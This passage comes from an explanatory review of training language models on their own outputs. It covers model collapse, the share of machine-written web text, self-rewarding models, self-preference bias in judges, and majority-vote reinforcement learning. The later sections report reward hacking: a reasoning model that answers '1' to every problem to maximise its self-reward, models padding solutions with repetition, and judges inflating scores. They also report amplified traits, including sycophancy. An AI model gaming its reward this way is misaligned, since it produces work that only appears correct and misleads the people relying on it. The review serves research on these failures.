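The sides also disagree about what counts as collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues, in their theory, reserve the word for an error that grows without limit, and they list three other uses in the literature: output that shrinks to one or a few types, output that becomes uniform, and artefacts that grow from one model to the next. Dohmatob and colleagues count an extra error that more data cannot remove as collapse. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, call a model collapsed if its error is much larger than that of a model trained on the same amount of real data. The estimate with an error of 1.63 after 100 rounds has not collapsed by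 Gerstgrasser and colleagues' definition, but it has by Wu, Zhou and Su's, because real data would have given an error of 0.01.

Wu, Zhou and Su also drop the assumption that a model learns only from its own earlier versions. They draw an arrow from one model to another if the second trains on the first one's output, and they assume that new data replaces old in each round. In one case, model A trains only on its own output, while model B trains on A's output and on a stable source such as human text. A collapses, and B does too because A's growing errors keep entering its training data. If A also received some text from the stable source, both models' errors would stay under control. A developer's own supply of real text is therefore not enough to prevent collapse if its model also trains on the output of models that have none.

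### How much of the web is machine-written

Three studies estimate the share of web text that AI systems generated or edited. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled newly published websites from the Internet Archive. The Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sampled 490,000 English pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that developers often use for training. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) sampled 5.1 million pages in all languages from Common Crawl.

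| Study | Pages | Date | AI-generated or AI-edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolezal and colleagues | newly published | mid-2025 | 35% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | all English | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | all languages | August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English only | August 2026 | 33% |

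Much of the variation comes from whether new pages or all pages are counted, since a page from 2015 cannot contain ChatGPT's writing. Only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and Pew Research Center cautions that these pages are not a random subset.

The gap between 10% and 33% for English pages is harder to explain, because both studies used the same archive and the same detector, Open Pangram. Bestvater and colleagues counted the pages it flagged. Visokay and colleagues added a second detector for English, corrected for missed and wrongly flagged pages, and excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of text. These choices could account for a large difference, but the true share for English could still be anywhere between 10% and 33%.

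Visokay and colleagues found that the machine-written share of pages grew by 4.6 percentage points per year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points per year after that. This total share can keep rising even if the fraction of new pages that are machine-written stays level, because new pages replace old ones. Visokay and colleagues also cite an analysis by the company Graphite in which the fraction among new English articles stayed about level from early 2025 to early 2026.

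A model's training data also depends on which sites its developer collects. In August 2026 the share was 30% on .com sites and 6% on .edu and .gov sites. It was 28% on the sites with the fewest important links and 12% on the best-connected ones, such as the Internet Archive and large institutions.

If 35% of new text is generated, the web is still below the one-half threshold at which Amin and colleagues found that learning slows down. But these studies count pages rather than words, and they count a page that a person wrote and a model polished the same as one that a model wrote alone. The theorems also leave out some outside signal that people add when they ask for a text, correct it and decide to publish it.

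Dolezal and colleagues found that AI-generated or AI-assisted sites were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other sites, and much more positive in tone. They did not find significant evidence that factual accuracy or variety of style had declined as the share of such sites rose. Early collapse would make text more similar, but current models could write this way even if no generated text had ever entered their training data.

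### Filtering and checking

Evidence from commercial models is scarce. The largest language models that Shumailov and Gerstgrasser and their colleagues trained had about 125 million parameters, far fewer than commercial ones. Commercial models have kept improving while the share of generated text rose, but their developers changed the amount of data, the computing power and the training methods at the same time. Testing the effect of generated text would require a second model of the same size, trained without it. Dolezal and colleagues expect any harm to occur in the first stage of training, which uses web text, because later stages mostly rely on newly made data.

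Developers can reduce the share of generated text in their data before training. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes proposals to detect such text by watermarks, a remedy that researchers at Google suggested for machine translations in 2011. A statistical detector could identify generated text without the cooperation of whoever generated it. Open Pangram mistakenly flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. If a filter removed that share of the human text and 90% of the generated text, the generated share of a dataset would fall from 35% to about 5%. In Hardt's loop with a fixed share, each round would then remove 95% of the remaining error instead of 65%. However, detectors work poorly on very short texts, and a filter that mistakes unusual human writing for machine output would itself remove rare cases.

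Another option is to keep generated text but check it. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Yunzhen Feng and others that good enough verification can reduce collapse. If a model gets 20% of its answers wrong, and a checker rejects nine in ten of the wrong ones and none of the right ones, only 2.4% of the remaining answers are wrong. The next model then trains on more accurate answers than its predecessor's unfiltered output. The checker adds outside information about which answers are right, even though a model wrote them all. But it can only select from the answers it receives, so it cannot restore a rare answer that the model has stopped giving.

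Developers still need human-written text for rare cases. Common Crawl's scans go back to 2008, so older human text remains available for training. That older text doesn't cover events after 2022. To cover those events, developers have to find human writing on a web where it is increasingly mixed with the output of earlier models.

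## Language models that judge their own answers

A checker can keep wrong answers out of a training set, but many requests to a language model, such as writing a poem or giving advice, have no single right answer. For these, developers collect *preference data*. An annotator marks the better of two answers to the same request, and training then makes the model more likely to write answers like the chosen one. Human annotation is slow and expensive. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, paid $78 to have two language models score 2,000 answers, and estimated that human annotators would have cost $5,000 to $7,500. But if the model in training also chooses the better answers, its own preferences become its next training targets.

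### From human preferences to model-written ones

The older way of training on preferences starts with a separate *reward model*, which learns from human choices to predict how highly people would rate an answer. Developers then freeze it and use reinforcement learning to raise the ratings it gives to the language model's answers. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and others introduced in 2023, skips the reward model and trains the language model on the pairs themselves. It compares the model with a fixed *reference*, usually a copy from before this training. For a chosen answer w and a rejected answer l, it computes

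r = β · [ln(p(w)/p_ref(w)) − ln(p(l)/p_ref(l))],

where p is the probability that the model gives to an answer, p_ref is the reference's probability, and β is a setting, often 0.1. (This β has nothing to do with the feedback strength b.) The loss is −ln σ(r), where σ(r) = 1/(1 + e^(−r)) turns r into a number between 0 and 1.

At the start the model equals the reference, so r is 0. Each training step widens the gap between the two answers' probabilities, with a force proportional to 1 − σ(r), which starts at 0.5. When the ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the rejected answer's has grown a millionfold, a small change for a text of several hundred tokens, r is 1.4 and 1 − σ(r) has fallen to 0.2.

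This formula works the same way whether a person or a model picks the better answer. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had already replaced part of the human annotation in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They wrote a list of principles and had a language model criticise and revise its own answers in light of them. A model then used the principles to choose between pairs of answers, and the researchers trained a reward model on these choices. People still supplied the principles and the preferences about which answers were helpful. The reward model stayed fixed while the language model learned from it, so the language model's progress could not change how its answers were scored.

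### Three versions of a self-rewarding model

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) removed that separation in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on 3,200 requests and answers from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations that people wrote and ranked, and on 1,630 examples of how to judge an answer. Open Assistant contained no written judgements, so an early version of the model wrote them, and Yuan and colleagues kept those whose scores put the answers in the same order as the human rankings.

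From then on, each round went as follows:

1. A separate, fixed model writes new requests.
2. The current model writes four answers to each request.
3. The same model scores each answer from 0 to 5, with a point each for qualities such as relevance and clarity. It does this three times, and the scores are averaged.
4. The answers with the highest and lowest scores become a preference pair, unless they tie.
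5. DPO on these pairs produces the next model, which returns to step 2.

Yuan and colleagues count the model trained only on the starting data as the first iteration, so their three iterations include two rounds of self-rewarding. The win rate in the table comes from AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 requests with GPT-4 Turbo's. "Agreement" is how often the model ranks two answers the same way people did.

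| Iteration | Win rate | Agreement with people | Answer length (characters) | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (starting data only) | 9.94% | 78.7% | 1,092 | 60.3% |
| 2 | 15.38% | 80.4% | 1,552 | 59.3% |
| 3 | 20.44% | 81.7% | 2,552 | 57.7% |

The model became a slightly better judge even though the new pairs contained no examples of judging. Yuan and colleagues suggest that judging is another instruction-following task, so it improves along with the others. But the human rankings used as judging examples helped more. They raised agreement by almost 14 points from 65.1%, while the two rounds of self-rewarding added three.

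The answers more than doubled in length, which probably explains part of the higher win rate, because the grader was another language model and such graders tend to favour long answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) found that doubling the length of a medical answer was associated with a rise of 1.3 places when model judges ranked eight answers. Yuan and colleagues also favoured the later iterations when they compared answers to 50 requests themselves, without knowing which model had written each one.

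The model did not improve at mathematics or logical reasoning on AlpacaEval, and its scores on separate tests of school maths and science fell by a few points. Yuan and colleagues conclude that their method mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has. This is to be expected, because a model that cannot solve a problem often cannot tell which of its four attempts is right.

### Why the gains fade

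Yuan and colleagues expected the improvement to level off eventually. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran four rounds with a smaller model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Its win rate rose from 6.0% to 11.0%, 15.7%, 17.1% and then 19.7%. Over the same rounds, the gap between GPT-4o-mini's quality scores for the chosen and rejected answers shrank to a ninth of its original size.

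The rejected answers come from the same model as the chosen ones, so they improve too. Suppose a model's four answers to a request deserve scores of 2, 3, 4 and 5. The best and worst answers differ by three points, and the model can learn a lot from that pair. If a later model's answers all deserve between 4.7 and 5, the best and worst differ by at most 0.3 points, and noise in the scores may determine which answer is chosen.

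Each DPO update is the direction that makes the chosen answer more likely minus the direction that makes the rejected answer more likely, so the two directions nearly cancel when the answers are nearly the same. Wang and colleagues proved that the size of this difference is at most a constant times the distance between the model's internal representations of the two answers. The training signal therefore vanishes as that distance goes to zero, whether the answers are good or bad.

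One remedy takes the chosen and rejected answers from models at different stages of training. If the initial model's worst answer scores lower than the current model's worst, that answer becomes the rejected one. Training on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model. If this model's best answer scores higher than the current model's best, it becomes the chosen answer in a second set of pairs, which is used to train the actual next model. Two rounds of this method took about as much computation as four ordinary rounds and raised the win rate to 29.4%.

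Most of the benefit came from the old rejected answers. Four rounds with them but without the future model gave a win rate of 29.1%. The benefit also varied a lot between models. Compared with ordinary self-rewarding, the win rate rose from 18.1% to 35.9% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, but only from 32.9% to 33.7% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

### Judging the judgements

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) had earlier argued that the gains fade because self-rewarding trains the model to answer but not to judge. Its method adds a third role for the model, *meta-judge*. The model writes seven answers to each request and eleven judgements of each answer. It then takes the answer whose scores vary most, compares the judgements of that answer two at a time, and decides which follows the scoring rules better. The best and worst judgements form a DPO pair, as do the best and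 worst answers.

The method also counteracts the preference for length. It chooses the shortest answer among those with scores close to the highest and rejects the longest among those with scores close to the lowest. Over four rounds, the answers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model stayed at about 2,000 characters, while the model's length-adjusted win rate rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. Ordinary self-rewarding with the same length rule reached 35.5%, so the meta-judge accounted for about four of the 16.5 points gained.

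Training the judge created its own feedback loop. When two judgements gave different scores, the meta-judge picked the one with the higher score 63% of the time at first and 98% of the time after a round of training. The judge learned from these choices to give higher scores. Its average score for answers from the original model rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, although that model had not changed. With nearly every answer scoring close to the maximum, the scores distinguish less between good and bad answers. The last two rounds trained the model only to answer, not to judge. The judge's agreement with human rankings had improved at first, but the improvement did not last.

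A meta-judge is the same model as the judge it evaluates, so it adds no outside information about which judgements are right. Wang and colleagues tried replacing the self-judge with Auto-J, a separate judging model. The 13-billion-parameter version improved the results of both ordinary self-rewarding and their own method, while the 6-billion-parameter version did about as well as the self-judge.

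### What the theory guarantees

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains mathematically why the loop can improve a model without collapsing. The paper assumes that the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability the model itself gives it. Each round of training aims for a new model that has a high average reward and stays close to the current one. With this reward, the ideal update raises every answer's probability to a power greater than 1, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

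Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 60% and another 40%, and each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 100%. The first answer's probability rises to 69%, then 84%, then 96%. This process, called sharpening, has the same effect even if the first answer is wrong.

The theorem of Fu and colleagues concerns how often the final model still lacks confidence in its own likeliest answer. After T rounds with n pairs each, the share of requests on which that answer has a probability of 1 − δ or less is at most about

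1/(γδ√n) · [1/√c + √κ₀/(1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)],

leaving out constants and logarithms. Here κ₀ measures how unsure the first model is, as the average of 1 divided by the probability of its likeliest answer. The number c is the lowest probability that any likeliest answer has in any round, and γ measures how far the likeliest answer stays ahead of the runner-up. With 10,000 pairs per round and c = 0.01, each further round divides the term containing κ₀ by about 3.3, so an unsure start soon stops mattering.

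But "success" in this theorem means confidence, and the likeliest answer need not be correct or even good. In the ideal update, the answer that is likeliest at the start always stays likeliest as the model's uncertainty fades, so any mistake in it becomes entrenched.

The bound is also weak for long texts. If the most likely token never has a probability above 90%, the most likely answer of 100 tokens has a probability of at most 0.9^100, about 0.003%. Then 1/√c is at least 194, and the bound is of little use unless n is well above 37,000. Yuan and colleagues used fewer than 7,000 pairs per round, and their model wrote out scores instead of using probabilities as rewards. The two kinds of reward may still be related. Ansari and colleagues cite work by Koki Wataoka and others, who found that model judges tend to favour text with low perplexity.

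### Does a model favour its own answers?

*Self-preference bias* is the tendency of a model judge to rate its own answers higher than their quality warrants. It is hard to measure whether the higher ratings are unwarranted, because a strong model that picks its own answer over a weak model's 90% of the time may be right.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, treat a judge's score as the answer's quality plus a bias. They estimate the bias by comparing the judge's verdicts with the majority verdict of three other strong models. One Qwen model with 72 billion parameters gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3% against a Llama model's. The Llama model put that figure at 50.0%, which makes the Qwen model look biased, but the three outside judges put it at 54.5%. The smallest Qwen model, with half a billion parameters, overrated itself by 41.7 points, and one with 14 billion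 by 2.1. (On a sample of 100 requests, the outside judges agreed with human annotators 74% of the time, so they are an imperfect standard.)

When answers can be checked, researchers can test whether a model's preference for its own answers is justified. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) reports that stronger models favour their own answers more, but that much of this preference is justified because their answers are better. The preference is still harmful when a judge picks its own wrong answer.

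That pattern has a simpler explanation than bias. A model that cannot answer a question may also be bad at judging answers to it, whoever wrote them. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 35.5% of being the better ones. It gave other models' wrong answers almost exactly the same probability, so it judged poorly but was not biased toward its own answers. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model did prefer its own mistakes, giving them an average probability of about 65%, compared with 42% for other models' mistakes.

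Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference exceeded this control, and about half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant. The remaining self-preference was often largest in the larger models, whereas Chen and colleagues had found less bias in larger models. The two studies measure bias differently. Chen and colleagues average over all answers, and small models make many judging errors that this method counts as bias. Roytburg and colleagues look only at cases where the judge's answer was worse, and subtract the errors it makes when judging other models.

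Two more recent studies differ on the direction of the bias. Yang and colleagues tested 20 models on pairs of answers that two outside judges had scored as practically equal. They measured how often a model picked its own answer in both orders of presentation, minus how often it picked a given answer when neither was its own. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear bias. The extremes were LongCat-Flash-Chat, at 31 points in its own favour, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 23 points against itself.

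Ansari and colleagues had eight newer models answer 620 questions from practising doctors and then rank all eight answers to each. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other seven models did, by 1.22 places on average. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for a small Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The models did not know which model had written each answer, and telling them made the gap slightly smaller. They therefore seem to respond to style or to the kind of answer they would give themselves, rather than to the author's name. Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, so it is unclear how often the other seven models were right when they disagreed with a model about its own answer.

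In a self-rewarding loop, a judge's bias does harm when it favors some candidates over others. If the judge favors long answers or familiar phrases, the candidate that is longest or has the most of those phrases wins, and the next model produces more answers like it. A uniform preference for the model's own answers does no harm, because all four candidates come from the same model and an equal bonus for each doesn't change which ones the method picks as best and worst.

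### Seven traits and three ways of passing them on

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested whether such tendencies grow when models learn from their predecessors. ("Idempotent" means that repeating an operation changes nothing further.) They gave models from the Qwen 3 and Llama 3 families one of seven traits by training them on a small set of examples:

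- *bliss*, a mystical and gushing tone
- *lucky*, a superstitious optimism
- hopelessness
- sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear
- misanthropy
- pessimism about the shares of the chipmaker NVIDIA
- *misalignment*, which included giving harmful advice

Each model then generated training data for the next. GPT-4o-mini scored the strength of the trait from 1 to 100, and Roe and colleagues counted a run as *amplification* if the score in round four or later was at least 15 points higher than the first trained model's.

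In the first method, each new model started from the original weights and learned to imitate its predecessor's answers to users. The traits mostly persisted or faded. With enough data, bliss stayed about level for 20 rounds. In some runs a trait grew, but the growth was sensitive to small changes in the setup. The lucky trait grew in runs with 24 starting examples and 30 or 40 new ones per round, but with 26 starting examples it fell almost to zero by round six. Roe and colleagues repeated one of the runs in which the lucky trait had grown ten times with different random numbers, and it grew in none of them. Sycophancy grew in five of ten repeats. When they also retrained the first model, no trait grew in any repeat.

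The second method used free-form documents instead of conversations, to imitate how generated text enters a model's early training through the web. Roe and colleagues tried it with bliss, misalignment and the NVIDIA trait, and found amplification in 12 of 270 runs. The clearest cases had only 30 documents per round. With 50, the trait stayed level or faded.

Roe and colleagues got a different result with DPO, which they tested on the lucky, bliss, misalignment and misanthropy traits. In each pair, the chosen answer came from the previous round's model and the rejected answer from the original model. When each round continued from the last round's weights, DPO reliably amplified the traits across a wide range of settings, in some runs to an extreme. It mostly did not amplify them when each round restarted from the original weights. The one exception combined a constant learning rate with a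 large dataset per round, and even there the scores stopped rising after the second round.

A simple calculation shows why restarting matters so much. Suppose the trait scores 10 in the original model and 30 in the first trained one, and each round of DPO moves a model by half the difference between the chosen and the rejected answers. If training continues from the latest weights, the score goes from 30 to 40, 55 and 77.5, because each round adds half of the latest model's gap over the original to the latest model's score. If training restarts, that half is added to the original score of 10 instead, and the score goes from 30 to 20, 15 and 12.5. The feedback strength is therefore 1.5 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. If each round moved the model much further, the trait could grow even after a restart. This may be what happened in the exception, though this simple rule does not explain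 why the growth then stopped.

Amplification usually damaged the text. In the imitation runs, a model with an extreme lucky trait wrote little except emojis. Under continual DPO, the grader still rated most answers as coherent, but the sentences became very short and repetitive. Roe and colleagues consider continual DPO the most worrying of the three methods because a model can become more biased and still appear to work.

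Roe and colleagues used no judge in these DPO experiments. They built the pairs so that the recent model always won, to represent users who consistently prefer the latest version. Their result shows what such a preference would do if it existed, but not how common it is. The datasets were also tiny compared with commercial ones, and only 12 questions measured each trait.

Still, the arrangement closely resembles the remedy of Wang and colleagues, which also trains the model to favor recent answers over those of the initial model and continues from the latest weights. Their method requires a judge to score the recent answer higher, so only traits that raise the judge's score should grow. Length appears to be one of these traits, since the average answer in their experiment grew from 1,324 to 2,063 characters in two rounds.

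### Keeping the preferences tied to people

According to Roe and colleagues, nearly all developers of modern language models use some form of preference training, in which earlier models write or rank the candidate answers. Developers also often update a released model using new preferences from its users. These preferences are not necessarily an outside signal in the sense of the video example, because users may come to like what the model already does. People may also reward a trait such as sycophancy from the start, and repeated DPO would then strengthen it even without a model acting as judge.

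Roe and colleagues recommend limiting how many rounds of DPO are run in a row before restarting from the original model. They also advise developers to track undesirable traits that are likely to get good ratings, such as exaggerated positivity and excessive hedging. They suggest, but have not tested, alternating DPO with training on a fixed, curated set of examples. This would bring back the same outside signal in every round, much as the fresh human labels did for the photo-tagging model.

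Changing the judging procedure reduces the bias only partly and inconsistently. Yang and colleagues had the judge compare two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then decide by majority vote. This reduced the bias by an average of 31.5% in strongly biased models. Having the judge reason in writing before its verdict reduced harmful self-preference in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, but Roytburg and colleagues got inconsistent results with their control, and some Qwen models became more biased. In the medical rankings, removing the list of scoring criteria left the bias about the same.

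Ansari and colleagues recommend panels of judges from different model families. Judges from a single family are a poor substitute, since they ranked their own family's answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. A mixed panel can cancel only the preferences that its members do not share. If they all prefer long answers, developers need human rankings that the model has never trained on to detect it, such as the 541 examples that Yuan and colleagues set aside.

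## Reasoning models rewarded for agreeing with themselves

Correct solutions to a maths problem must all end with the same answer, so a program can score a language model's solutions by counting how often each final answer comes up, without asking the model to judge them. This method suits *reasoning models*, which write out their working before they give a final answer. Developers usually train them by reinforcement learning on problems with known answers. Such problems are scarce, especially hard ones, so in 2025 several groups replaced the known answer with the model's own most common one.

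### A vote in place of the answer key

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, used the following procedure:

1. The model writes 64 solutions to a problem, with some randomness so that they differ.
2. A program extracts the final answers, and the most common one becomes the label.
3. A solution earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.
4. Training on 32 of the solutions makes those with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.
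5. The updated model returns to step 1, so the label for a problem can change the next time it comes up.

Suppose 13 of the 32 solutions give the most common answer. The average reward is 0.41, so training makes those 13 more likely, with a weight of 0.59, and the other 19 less likely, with a weight of 0.41. Some versions rescale these weights. If all 32 agree, every reward equals the average and the update does nothing. The label is a pseudo-label like those in image classification, except that the model produces a new one at every step.

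TTRL, short for "test-time reinforcement learning", trains a model on the test questions themselves, without their answers. With it, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model from 2024, improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, though current reasoning models score far higher. The same model improved from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, but its score fell slightly on a test of graduate-level science. On AIME, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model improved from 4.6% to 10.0%, and one Mistral model fell from 0.8% to zero.

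Some of the gain may come from finishing solutions within the token limit rather than from better mathematics. When Zuo and colleagues trained a smaller Qwen model on the easiest MATH-500 problems, its average solution shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624. The limit was 3,072 tokens, so the original model probably often ran out of space before stating an answer.

Still, the models learned to do more than give their usual majority answer on the first try. On another competition set, the smaller model's average accuracy after training was more than 20 points higher than that of its original majority vote.

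On AIME 2024, the vote initially picked the right answer for only 37% of the problems, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". Suppose 5 of 100 solutions are right, 15 share a wrong answer that wins the vote, and 80 give various other wrong answers. Those 80 correctly get no reward, so 80% of the rewards are correct. But all 15 rewarded solutions are wrong, and the 5 right ones get no reward. Reward accuracy of this kind cannot by itself explain why a model gets better at mathematics.

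### How voting sharpens the answers

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out what the vote does to a single problem. They assume that training maximises the average reward minus a penalty, τ times a standard measure of how far the new model has moved from the previous one. (The paper calls this number β.) The best new model under this rule multiplies the probability of each solution by e^(reward/τ) and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Solutions with the majority answer have a reward of 1 and the rest have 0, so

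new odds of the majority answer = e^(1/τ) · old odds.

With τ = 1, each full update multiplies the odds by about 2.72. An answer that starts at a probability of 40% rises to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. The increase is the same whether the answer is right or wrong. If it is wrong, and the right answer started at 35%, three updates reduce the right answer's probability to 4%.

The theorem of He and colleagues states that the majority answer's probability converges to 100% if the same answer keeps winning the vote and every update covers at least a fixed fraction of the full step. Near the end, each full update multiplies the remaining probability of other answers by e^(−1/τ), or about 0.37 for τ = 1. The different ways of reaching the majority answer keep their relative frequencies, so the final model is the original one with all other answers removed. This is much like the sharpening that Fu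 and colleagues derived for self-rewarding models.

Real training takes smaller steps, but He and colleagues saw the same result when they trained on four problems one at a time. The majority answers started with shares between 7% and 15%, and all had passed 98% after 50 steps. In another test, they trained a model separately on each of 25 problems, rewarding confidence instead of using a vote. The model's preferred answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, it just became more certain.

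Taking more samples helps only if the right answer is already the most likely one. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish errors caused by a small sample from errors caused by the model's underlying preference. If a problem has only two possible answers and the model gives the right one 60% of the time, the vote is wrong about 27% of the time with 9 samples, 12% with 33 and 5% with 65. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the vote is wrong 73%, 88% and 95% of the time with the same sample sizes, so extra samples make the label more likely to be wrong. Their method gives less influence to solutions that fit the model's current preferences poorly, especially on problems with a close vote. It matched or beat the best earlier method in 24 of 30 comparisons, but it cannot correct a mistake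 that nearly all the solutions share, because such a vote looks reliable.

### Rewarding confidence directly

Voting requires answers that a program can compare. Other methods reward a model for being confident in its own text, measured by the probabilities it gave to possible tokens as it wrote. He and colleagues compared majority voting with four of these rewards:

- *Probability* multiplies together the probabilities of all the tokens in the solution.
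- *Trajectory-level entropy* takes the average logarithm of those probabilities.
- *Token-level entropy* is higher when the model concentrates its probability on few tokens at each position.
- *Self-certainty* measures how far the probabilities at each position are from being equal for every token in the vocabulary.

All four sharpen the model's existing preferences, but each also rewards something besides a confident answer. The probability reward multiplies the probabilities of a solution's tokens, so ten tokens at 90% each score 0.35 and twenty score 0.12. The model therefore learned to write very short solutions. The two entropy rewards are averages, so a model can raise them by adding predictable text. Adding an equally long stretch of repetition with no uncertainty to a solution halves its average entropy. Models trained on these rewards filled their solutions with repeated text. Accuracy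 fell most slowly with self-certainty and majority voting.

### From rising accuracy to one answer for everything

Longer training revealed a more serious problem. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with majority voting on three sets of problems. On two of them, it reached about the same accuracy on new problems as training with true answers. On the third, a harder collection of 17,398 problems called DAPO, accuracy rose for about 400 to 600 steps and peaked at three quarters of the level that training with true answers eventually reached. Accuracy then fell sharply, while the reward the model gave itself jumped.

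After 1,200 steps, the model responded to every problem with a few random words and the final answer 1. Giving the same answer to every problem earns the highest possible reward because all the solutions to each problem agree. Accuracy also collapsed on one of the easier datasets when Shafayat and colleagues trained for more than two passes through it.

He and colleagues found the same rise and fall with all five of their rewards, using a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters. They varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the number of solutions and the penalty for diverging from the original model. Nearly all settings eventually made the model worse. The most stable combination lasted about 1,000 steps, or four passes through DAPO. The starting model also strongly affected how long training lasted. With settings chosen to speed up the collapse, seven models lasted between 14 and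 195 steps.

The sharpening theorem does not quite predict that a model will end up answering 1 to everything. It assumes that the first majority answer to each problem remains the majority answer, so a model should settle on a different fixed answer for each problem, many of them correct. Instead, the model no longer gives most of its original majority answers. Some effect of training must have spread from one problem to another, which the theorem cannot describe because it treats each problem separately.

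### Wrong votes that cancel

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) starts from this influence between problems. Each training step adds up the *gradients* (the directions in which to change the weights) from a whole batch of problems, then updates the weights they all share. In batches of 64 to 128 problems, a problem's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. A wrong label therefore has little effect on its own problem and matters mainly if it pushes the weights in the same direction as other wrong labels.

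As in Q-learning on long tasks, unrelated errors add up much more slowly than errors that point the same way. The gradients from correct answers partly share a direction, because skills such as careful algebra help with many problems. In a large enough batch, that shared part outweighs the unrelated errors.

To make this exact, Wilson and colleagues split the update from voted labels into a part along the true-answer update and a part at right angles to it. The first part only affects how far the model moves. The second changes the direction, and its length divided by the length of the true-answer update is the *misdirection* R. For a batch of B problems,

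R² = ε · k² · [1 + (εB − 1)ρₑ] / [1 + (B − 1)ρ].

ε is the fraction of problems whose majority answer is wrong, and k is the typical size of one problem's sideways error relative to the size of one true-answer gradient. ρ measures how closely the true-answer gradients of different problems line up, from 0 for unrelated directions to 1 for identical ones, and ρₑ is the same measure for the sideways errors.

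Suppose half the majority answers are wrong, k is 1 and ρ is 0.02. If the errors are unrelated (ρₑ = 0), the misdirection is 0.29 with 256 problems and 0.03 with 25,600. If the errors line up as well as the true gradients do, the misdirection is 0.54 with 256 problems, and no batch size can bring it below 0.50. The error rate still matters, but a larger batch can make up for it when the errors are unrelated.

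### Measuring the direction of an update

Wilson and colleagues tested this on five Qwen and Llama models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They had each model write solutions, then calculated the gradients that voted labels and true answers would produce from the same solutions. They compared the gradients' directions using the *cosine* of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions.

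Two updates from true answers agreed only partly when they came from different problems, with cosines between 0.37 and 0.84. An update from votes agreed with one from true answers about as well. After correction for the limited number of problems, the cosine between vote updates and true-answer updates was 1 within the margin of error for all five models. In a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the voting errors on different problems were no better aligned than the gradients from random rewards.

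They then corrupted the true rewards in two ways. One flipped each reward at random with a fixed probability. The other took the reward away from the longest correct solutions and gave it to the shortest incorrect ones. The table shows the corrected cosines for the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Sampling error can push these estimates slightly above 1.

| Reward | Wrong rewards | Cosine with true-answer update |
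|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Random flips | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| Random flips | 30.8% | 1.04 |
| Flips by length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| Flips by length | 31.4% | −0.13 |
| Self-certainty | – | 0.90 |

Flipping rewards at random doesn't change the direction of the expected update, because every solution's reward is equally likely to be flipped. With 30% of rewards flipped, a correct solution earns 0.7 on average and an incorrect one 0.3. The difference is 0.4 instead of 1, so the update is 40% as large. Flipping rewards according to solution length also teaches the model to write shorter solutions on every problem. Rewarding self-certainty similarly favours one kind of solution across problems.

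Wilson and colleagues excluded problems that the model always or never solved from the main comparison, because true answers give no gradient on them. When all of the model's solutions are wrong, however, the vote still rewards the most common mistake. Putting the excluded problems back for the 4-billion-parameter model barely changed the corrected cosine, which stayed at about 0.99, but raised the misdirection in the actual batch from 0.43 to 0.75. The errors from these problems also seem to cancel on average, but a batch of 256 problems still contains a lot of them.

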